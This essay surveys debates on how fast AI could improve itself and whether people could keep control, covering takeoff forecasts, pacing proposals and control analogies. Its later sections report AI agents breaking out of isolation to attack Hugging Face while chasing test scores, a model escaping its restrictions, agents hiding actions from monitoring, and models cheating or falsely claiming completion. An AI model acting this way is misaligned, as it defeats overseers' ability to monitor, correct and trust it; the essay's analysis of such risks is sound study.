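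Speed also differs from continuity, which is about whether progress follows its earlier path or jumps. An AI that improves tenfold every month in thousands of small steps is fast and continuous. A single discovery that delivers five years of normal progress overnight is a jump, but if the old pace then resumes, superintelligence could still be decades away. Much of Christiano's essay defends continuity. He argues that before any AI is great at improving itself, people will already be using one that is mediocre at it. History mostly supports him. AI Impacts searched past technologies for sudden jumps and found only ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once on some measure. One of them was the atomic bomb, so rare jumps can still matter a great deal.

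### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom's own account of speed is a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that people and the AI put into improving the AI. Recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Suppose people always supply 10 units of effort and the AI supplies as many units as its own level. The total rises from 11 units at level 1, nearly all from people, to 110 at level 100, nearly all from the AI. That makes progress ten times as fast if recalcitrance has stayed the same, but no faster if recalcitrance has also risen tenfold.

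The fraction can't be used to predict anything until someone estimates its numerator and denominator. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, partly because recalcitrance might be low around the human level. There might be plenty of spare computers for a new AI to move onto, and an AI that had just learned to read well might absorb whole libraries in a short time. Both reasons now look weaker, because the leading companies are short of chips and developers train their models on much of the available text before the models reach human level. Bostrom's third reason, that one missing insight might hold everything else back, could still be right. But without the other two, a takeoff that lasts only hours is harder to imagine.

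### One project or many firms

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about takeoff in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky used the comparison between chimpanzee and human brains to argue that a few insights into how a mind should work could make an enormous difference. Human scientists can't use their discoveries to redesign their own brains, but an AI could use each gain to improve its own design. Because insights bring progress in large jumps, one project might cross the critical point well before its rivals. A small team's AI could then do everything for itself, without trading or sharing, and might overtake the rest of the world.

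Hanson replied that innovation rarely works like this. Most of it comes from many small improvements, spread across many firms that copy, buy and learn from one another. A firm that kept its discoveries secret and made all its own tools would normally fall behind. He also thought that a mind's power lies largely in how much it knows, and that no single insight provides all that knowledge.

Hanson still expected fast change. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, about every thousand years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether growth would happen in one place or across the whole economy.

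Hanson was largely right about how companies would build AI. It takes thousands of researchers and vast sums of money, and several firms are competing for the lead. In a May 2026 analysis, Edwards and Emberson estimated that freely available models were only four months behind the best closed ones. Genewein and colleagues credit the growing efficiency of algorithms mostly to many incremental changes. The study that gave most of the credit to the transformer is evidence against this, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

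Yudkowsky was right about general methods. During the debate Hanson praised Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand. Today's models learn such facts from text, and the same fairly simple design also handles images and computer code. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone and within three days was beating the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as support for his side, but Hanson answered that Go is a single narrow game. Hanson had also expected software copies of human brains to arrive first, and nobody has come close to making one.

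Neither man's central claim has been tested yet, because Yudkowsky was talking about what happens after an AI can do research by itself. Close competition before that point is only limited evidence that competition will stay close afterwards. If the leader's pace rose tenfold, a rival four months behind would trail by more than three years of progress at today's pace. Ord gives this effect as a reason to expect a winner-take-all race.

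Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the same issues in 2021, and one event they both forecast has since happened. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores, though both failed the hardest problem. The result is mild evidence for Yudkowsky's view of AI because he thought it at least twice as likely as Christiano did, but it was only one contest.

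Economic growth so far is also slight evidence against Christiano's view. AI now does a large part of the work at the companies that build it, but world output is still growing at its old rate. If those companies fully automated their research in the next few years and reached superintelligence a year or two later, there would hardly be time for world output to double over four years first. The takeoff would then be fast by his definition, even if every step had been gradual.

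### The case for a slow pace

François Chollet's 2017 essay on the intelligence explosion uses science as an example of a system that already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet Chollet sees no acceleration in progress. He doubts that physics achieved more between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before. He concludes that progress gets harder about as fast as effort grows, so AI research would also advance at a steady pace.

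But better AI software can directly enlarge the AI workforce, whereas discoveries in physics don't produce more physicists. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large that workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and an AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day, so those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. A leading company now employs a few thousand. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models, and it leaves out the chips those researchers would need for experiments. Still, human science has never multiplied its workforce a thousandfold within a few years,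 so we can't tell from its steady record what would happen if it did.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion need to show that growth would stay very fast for a long time, and that they haven't given enough evidence for this. He doubts it would because good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up the rest, and physical resources run out. He adds that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings, though that comparison depends on the scale, since each fixed gain in Elo rating multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent.

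Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but that doesn't show that a feedback loop would fade. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is about four doublings of research effort, over four decades in which chip density doubled about 20 times, or five times for each doubling of effort. Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, but the returns to research stayed far above 1, the level above which a loop of this kind accelerates. Thorstad's argument is stronger against an explosion that continues for thirty doublings than against one that lasts for eight or nine, which might be enough to change the world a great deal.

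In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AI could improve quickly in the laboratory and still take decades to transform society. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products and from their adoption by people and organisations, and they argue that adoption is the slow part. For example, factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings, jobs and habits around them.

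An AI company that automates its own research avoids most of this delay, because it is inventor, supplier and customer at once. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that companies fully automate, because it takes place mostly on computers, has many clear measures of success, and gives whoever automates it an advantage over competitors.

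Outside those companies, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds up much better. Chan and colleagues accept that even an AI superior to people in general might not greatly speed up technological progress, since new inventions still need experiments, supply chains and legal approval. Luuk illustrates the delay with a simulation in which an artificial researcher tests one idea after another. Its intelligence affects which idea it picks but not how long the test takes. When each test took 100 times as long, even a researcher that always picked the best available idea needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. Luuk also finds that greater intelligence brings only a limited speed-up, but that follows largely from his scoring intelligence between 0 and 1, so that a researcher that starts at 0.1 can't become more than ten times as intelligent. He accepts that purely digital work, which includes much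 of AI research, allows far quicker trial and error.

### A century of research in ten months

Forecasts of takeoff length are easy to confuse with forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Someone could expect AGI in 2050 and a one-week takeoff, or AGI in 2028 and a twenty-year takeoff. Most well-known dates, including those from prediction markets, are for AGI's arrival.

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, contains both. It starts with a "superhuman coder", which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The accompanying takeoff forecast put the median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence at about a year, with wide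 error margins.

It guessed how long each step would take human researchers alone, and then how many times faster AI would make the work. The last column below follows from the other two, assuming the speed-up grows by a constant percentage with each year's worth of progress.

| Step | With people alone | Speed-up from AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5× rising to 25× | 5 months |
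| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25× rising to 250× | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250× rising to 2,000× | 2 months |

Together, the 118 years of research take about ten months. That result depends heavily on the last two rows, for which nobody has data. If the speed-up stopped rising at 25 times, the same research would take about five years.

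The group's December 2025 model instead concentrates on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Progress accelerates if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose settings that gave a 38% chance of acceleration through better taste alone. With those settings, the model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding, and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his overall judgement, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy. His median was about two years. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's was about a year and a half, though Kokotajlo trusted the model even less on takeoff than on arrival dates.

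In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought asked how much progress an explosion in software alone would deliver. They start from AI that has just fully automated AI research, and guess that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast. They also vary the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. They estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. They don't estimate how long it would take to reach superintelligence, because nobody knows how many years of progress that requires.

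AI researchers have predicted longer takeoffs in surveys. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked about 170 specialists in 2012 and 2013 how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. AI Impacts put a similar question to more than 700 researchers in 2022 and got 10% and 60%. Its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers described an argument that automated research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About half gave the argument roughly even odds or better of being right. These answers are now old, and most respondents don't study takeoff for a living.

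### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues' paper has the most prominent authors in this debate. The 22 include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They think it could happen soon but give no probability. Bengio's co-authorship is consistent with his earlier reply to Gawdat, in which he doubted exact dates and multiples but not the possibility of smarter machines.

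The paper's central calculation assumes that AI does all AI research and that chips stay fixed. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields to get 1.40 for λ, the exponent on research labour, and 1.01 for β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks.

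That needs between eight and nine doublings, a roughly 360-fold gain in efficiency. Taken literally, the same equation implies that all thirty doublings, a billion-fold gain, would be complete about two months later. Chan and colleagues don't claim this. They note that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few per cent a year, and that the equations fail at the extreme.

A λ of 1.40 is also surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, while Jones's model assumes that researchers get in each other's way. The table repeats the calculation with λ set to 1, the highest value that Jones allows, and with different returns to research.

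| Returns to research | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.2 years |
| 1.4 | 1.9 years |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years |
| 1.07 | 7.6 years |
| 1 or less | never |

The change to λ adds only about half a year at the paper's average returns of roughly 1.4. Uncertainty about the returns matters far more. Ho and Whitfill's range for language models starts at 1.07, and their ranges for the other two fields extend well below 1. Chan and colleagues also suspect that past estimates are too high, because software and computing grew together and some software gains appear only at large scale. Other errors could make the estimates too low. For instance, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training.

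The forecasts cover different stretches, so the last column of the next table shouldn't be read as a ranking.

| Forecast | Stretch covered | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–13 | Human-level AI to superintelligence | Respondents' own judgement | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| AI Impacts' survey, 2022 | AI better than people at every task to AI vastly better at all professions | Respondents' own judgement | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
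| AI 2027 takeoff forecast, April 2025 | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | Speed-up reaches 2,000× | Median of about 1 year |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | The period after full automation of AI research | Software improves, chips stay fixed | 60% for over 3 years of progress in under 1 |
| AI Futures Project, model alone, December 2025 | Automated coding to superintelligence | Research taste drives progress | 26% within 1 year, 43% within 3 |
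| Lifland's overall judgement, December 2025 | Automated coding to superintelligence | AI also speeds up hardware and the economy | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Full automation to tenfold pace | Returns stay near 1.4, nothing else gets in the way | About 1.5 years, no probability |

The newer forecasts aren't independent. Davidson helped write both his own forecast and the September paper, and the paper and the Forethought work draw on some of the same estimates of returns. Several authors also work for companies trying to automate AI research, so they know it unusually well and have a stake in how people see it.

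### What the forecasters assume

Different definitions don't fully explain why forecasts of takeoff vary. AI Impacts' 2022 survey measures takeoff from the point when AI beats people at every task. That point comes after automated coding, so the survey should give a shorter takeoff. Yet its median answer was a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years, while Lifland thought this about as likely as not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, also finds that definitions don't fully explain disagreement about when AGI will arrive. It reports that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

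The length of takeoff depends heavily on how much progress speeds up as soon as AI research is fully automated. Chan and colleagues' calculation starts at today's pace, which in effect assumes that millions of AIs would at first work no faster than a few thousand people. If full automation immediately made progress eight times as fast, it would need to speed up by only another 25% to reach ten times today's pace. If a shortage of chips for experiments limited the initial speedup to twofold, nearly all the acceleration would have to come from the feedback loop, which the same shortage would probably limit too.

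Forecasters also disagree about what improves during takeoff. Davidson and Houlden mainly model gains in efficiency, which increase the number of AI workers. The AI Futures Project models gains in research taste, so the AIs choose better experiments and can get more from the same chips. A chip shortage therefore matters less in the second model, but taste is much harder to measure than efficiency.

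The speed of takeoff also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. A leading model's main training can last three months or more, so takeoff couldn't happen in days if every advance needed a new training run. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could instead keep improving one model after its main training, or train each new one with less computing power, but they say it is unclear how far either method can go. A shortage of data could also slow each round, especially in fields such as biology, where AI may have to wait for laboratory results.

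Finally, forecasters differ in what they take as the default. Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the history of technology and want evidence that AI research will be an exception, while Davidson and the AI Futures Project model the feedback loop and then look for whatever might stop it. The data are too weak to change either side's view much. To narrow the disagreement, Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and the computing power used to run AI systems that do research.

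## Would a slower takeoff keep people in control?

A slower takeoff would give people more chances to notice that an AI was going wrong and to correct it. They might not use those chances, though, and they could also lose control gradually over decades.

### Eight years between monthly reviews

Suppose a company's AI researchers think 100 times as fast as people. In a week they would do 700 days of thinking, or nearly two years. The table shows how much thinking they would do between some ordinary human checks.

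| Human check | AI thinking between checks, at 10 times human speed | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Daily look at the logs | 10 days | 3 months |
| Weekly meeting | 10 weeks | 1.9 years |
| Monthly review | 10 months | 8 years |
| Quarterly board meeting | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| Law that takes two years to pass | 20 years | 200 years |

These figures overstate progress, because the AIs would still have to wait for chips and experiments. They are a better guide to how much reasoning, code and planning the reviewers would have to catch up on.

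Ord thinks recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AIs can write and test training code at machine speed, but a company's managers still have to debate what to build, and society has to understand a new system before it can respond. AIs could do some of the safety research too, but much of it is hard to check, and they have improved more slowly at that kind of work.

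Fast progress could also make each new model a much bigger step up from the last. Ord argues that society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AIs do. Suppose a dangerous level of capability lies 40 points above today's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. People could study 19 models before one reaches that level if each release adds two points, but only one model if each release adds 20.

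A single AI with bad goals might deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it, since each generation helps build the next. People can prevent this by examining each new model before it starts work. If a new generation arrived every week, about four would start work between monthly reviews.

Faster progress also makes a lead of a few months equivalent to one of years, which Ord thinks makes a winner-take-all race more likely. Everyone else might then lack an AI good enough to check or resist the leader's. None of these dangers requires runaway growth, because research at ten times its present pace would bring many of them.

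### The first critical try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think people could never correct the mistake of building an AI that has the wrong goals and is able to take over the world. Before any system has that ability, people can catch a badly behaved AI, switch it off and train a better one. Afterwards, an AI with the wrong goals could stop them, so the first system able to take over has to be safe on the first try. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on Earth but can't bring back to repair a fault that appears only in space.

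In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano accepts that the critical try has to succeed, but argues that people can learn something useful from earlier failures. Researchers can train weak AIs to deceive them and find out which methods expose the deception. They can also release slightly stronger systems one at a time, and use AIs they already trust to help check new ones. The critical try would then come after many others and be much like the one before it.

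Yudkowsky and Soares answer that success with weak systems doesn't show what a stronger one will do once it could take control. An AI that understood its situation might behave well in every test while it waited for that chance. They also doubt that earlier AIs can do the hardest safety work. An AI too weak to be dangerous probably couldn't do it, and people would have to trust a stronger one before they knew how to make it trustworthy.

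This answer is weaker if progress comes in small steps. If the first AI able to take over is only slightly more capable than a model that researchers have studied for a year, much of what they learned would probably still apply. There may also be no sharp line between AIs that can take over and AIs that can't, because success depends on human defences and on what other AIs do. But small steps are little help against an AI that hides its goals until it can win. Some AIs of 2026 misbehaved long before they could take over anything, which suggests that at least some faults appear early. This is little evidence about AIs that hide their goals, because they would not have given themselves away.

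### Losing control without a takeover

A takeoff that lasted decades would avoid many of the dangers of speed, but people could still lose control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did nearly all the work and its owners paid nearly all the taxes, a government would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. People could lose control this way even if no AI planned a takeover or disobeyed an order.

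Each step towards handing control to AI could look sensible to whoever took it. A bank might let AI approve loans because it made fewer mistakes than the staff, and a minister might follow an AI's advice because it was usually right. Anyone who insisted on human decisions would be slower and more expensive than their competitors.

Checking the AI's work would also become harder. Liang's model of people working with AI assumes that the effort of checking grows in proportion to the amount of work. In one simulation, the AI correctly guessed 99% of what its users wanted, so they had few instructions left to give and spent about five-sixths of their remaining effort on checking. If that AI's output grew a hundredfold, people would have to check a hundred times as much or accept most of it unchecked. Automatic tests can help with code and proofs, but much less with strategy or policy. A slower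 takeoff would leave time to train more reviewers, but hardly enough to train a hundred times as many.

A slower takeoff would also give more groups time to build dangerous systems. If the cost of AI work keeps falling fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in five years, which thousands of organisations could afford. If 50 groups each had a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40% per year. But the spread of the technology would also make it harder for one company, or its AI, to dominate everyone else.

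Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that has barely begun, so there is little evidence for or against their account. People have handed many decisions to machines without losing control of them, and voters can reverse a bad policy while governments still depend on them. But voters would have to notice the problem in time and act on it even if that required sacrifices.

### Seven hundred agents

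The events of 2026 are an early test of how people respond to such warnings. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Between the 11th and 13th, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

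Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person would have done nearly two years' worth of human thinking in that week.

The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called it a warning for the whole industry. He was struck that agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

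The companies did respond. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose own incidents were less serious, stopped some cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). To test its new defences, the company had teams of agents try to break out, and they found previously unknown flaws. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their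 actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

These events partly support Christiano's view. People found serious faults while the systems were still too weak to do lasting damage, and they fixed many of those faults. But a model got past its restrictions again only ten weeks after the July attack, and OpenAI restarted training eleven days after that. Quick repairs like these may be enough for today's agents, but they would be much less reassuring if each failure could do far more harm.

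### Calls for a slower pace

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option of slowing down, which competition makes hard for any company or country to do alone. One signatory added that pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

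In his September essay, Amodei called for slower AI progress. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them to make later AIs safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models can teach researchers much more, so an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace.

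The US government was less receptive. Within two days, President Trump rejected guardrails on AI, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. That day he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

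In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams. Sanders renewed the call in November, after Alexandr Wang warned about superintelligence. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said his own company, Meta, would slow down.

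### Six weeks, or three days

On 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company wants to use the time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how closely it behaves as its developers intend. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to make later models more capable.

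In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks the benefits of AI are too great to give up. Delay can lead to deaths, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The six-week delay may achieve little by itself, since Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

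Outsiders also can't confirm that the delay is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start, and that the company kept releasing products throughout the autumn. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the promise of outside evaluators has been only partly kept because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

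The warnings of 2026 therefore led to corrections within weeks, but most were brief, voluntary and hard to verify. They also didn't produce an obvious slowdown, since METR reported in November that the pace at Anthropic had doubled.

### Counting the rounds

To limit the speed of AI research, governments need to know how fast it is going. Ord wants companies to report how long each round of improvement takes (the generation time), because a sharp fall could be an early sign of a takeoff. The reports would have to be frequent, since Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society this decade. Someone checking every February, for example, would not yet have seen this year's jump in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. Sarma and colleagues also expect companies to hesitate to act alone in publishing such figures, which could help competitors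 or attract regulators.

A compulsory waiting period would directly set a minimum time between generations. Amodei wants a law that would stop companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for its first 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait for every improved model would allow only about four rounds a year. In the earlier example, where each round takes 30% less time than the last, a three-month minimum increased the time needed for a billion-fold gain from 3.3 years to nine.

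The effect over the next few years would be smaller. In Lifland's model, if the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, it delays full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout takeoff, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. All these estimates are very uncertain. Older models could keep doing research during the wait, and a rule that covered only "significantly" better models would encourage companies to improve their models in many small steps.

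### How smart is too smart?

OpenAI's leaders want limits on capability as well as speed. On 30 November Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called for limits on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which society could relax as safety measures improved. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI would prefer to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests.

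A lower perplexity score means better prediction. OpenAI's scores fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026). Ordinary perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these figures are probably on a different scale. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that the score stays meaningful when models outgrow other tests. He concedes that it doesn't directly measure performance on the tasks people care about, and that better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score.

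Perplexity also can't show how much smarter than people an AI is. Language models already predict text better than people do, yet they are worse at many other things. Altman's limit would need a scale that covers both people and machines, which the claim of a billion-fold gap also lacks. Regulators could instead set limits on particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into protected computers or doing AI research without help.

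Amodei's proposed law would let officials block the training or use of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety measures. Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but expects disputes because the science of risk assessment is still poor. His group would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than risk, though better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed cap.

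### Slowing down with rivals

The usual objection to any of these limits is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing or their use of automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

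Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. These positions differ less than they seem to, because the United States could perhaps gain several months on its own, or even the year that Amodei hopes for, but a decade-long slowdown would need other countries to take part.

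So far the two governments have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, but not on any limit to development. A binding agreement would need inspectors who could detect secret training. They could easily find today's largest data centres, which use about as much power as a big city. But if the power needed for a given piece of AI work fell fourfold a year, as its cost may be doing, a job that now fills a one-gigawatt site would need only about 16 megawatts in three years. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell a site that small from an ordinary data centre.

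## Can people control a system far more capable than themselves?

Limits on the pace or intelligence of AI would matter much less if people could control a system far more capable than themselves. Gawdat thinks they couldn't, whether the system was ten times or a billion times smarter, according to Nordic Business Forum's *Mo Gawdat*. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project writes, in a post that CBS News quotes, that companies can't control even today's AIs, and that future ones will be much smarter and harder to understand.

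A large lead in ability doesn't by itself put a system beyond control. Stockfish is far better at chess than any person, but anyone can close the program. The argument that people would lose control also depends on the AI having aims that conflict with theirs and the means to act on them, and on people lacking trustworthy tools or other AIs that could help.

Ordinary training can give an AI aims that conflict with its users', even if it has no wish to harm them. Developers reward an AI for work that looks right, so it can learn to make bad work look right. This can happen even if, as an essay in the online magazine Persuasion argues, AIs won't spontaneously develop goals of their own. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites company tests with impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat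 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Impossible tasks invite cheating, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower.

Even an obedient superintelligence would leave most people without control. Kokotajlo points out that it would answer to "a tiny handful of people" at the company that built it.

### Flies, chimpanzees, babies and kings

Much of the debate about control relies on analogies. Gawdat compares people to a fly and AI to Einstein, but flies had no influence over Einstein's mind, whereas people choose how to train an AI and can test copies of it before they use it. The comparison also exaggerates what intelligence achieves, since no genius has ever eradicated houseflies. However, American scientists did eradicate the screwworm fly across the United States using a method flies could not have foreseen, which was to release huge numbers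 of sterile flies.

Chimpanzees are a more serious comparison. Humans have destroyed much of their habitat, mostly for timber and farmland rather than out of hatred, and an AI could likewise harm people while pursuing something else. But chimpanzees never had the chance to test early humans and keep only the helpful ones, as developers can try to do with AI. An unarmed person would also lose a fight with an adult chimpanzee. Human power over chimpanzees comes from weapons and organisation, and a new AI would have to acquire equivalents.

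Geoffrey Hinton has offered a more hopeful case, a baby controlling its mother, which he says is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. A baby's cries work because evolution gave mothers a strong urge to respond, so a far more capable being can still take care of a weaker one if it wants the weaker one to do well. The example doesn't show how to give an AI that wish. Evolution took millions of years to produce it in mothers, and some parents still neglect their children. Babies also have very little control, since they can get themselves fed but can't make decisions such as which doctor they see.

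Rulers have often governed people who knew far more than they did. A king who can't design a bridge can hire two engineers, ask each to inspect the other's plans, and dismiss either. This works partly because the engineers are rivals and fear punishment, which may not be true of two copies of the same AI. Control can also fail between people of similar intelligence. The Frankish kings left government to officials called mayors of the palace, and in 751 one mayor, Pepin, deposed the king and took the throne.

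Something similar could happen in business without a coup. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Arvind Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI. An executive who approves whatever the AI recommends is still formally in charge but has little control in practice.

### From intelligence to power

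In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people's power comes from tools rather than raw intelligence. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, contrasts this view with that of people who fear superintelligence. They tend to assume that a more capable AI will inevitably become more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of powerful AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable AIs from gaining that power. *AI as Normal Technology* suggests methods such as audits, automatic shut-offs and least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires, so that an AI that plans delivery routes wouldn't have the company's bank password.

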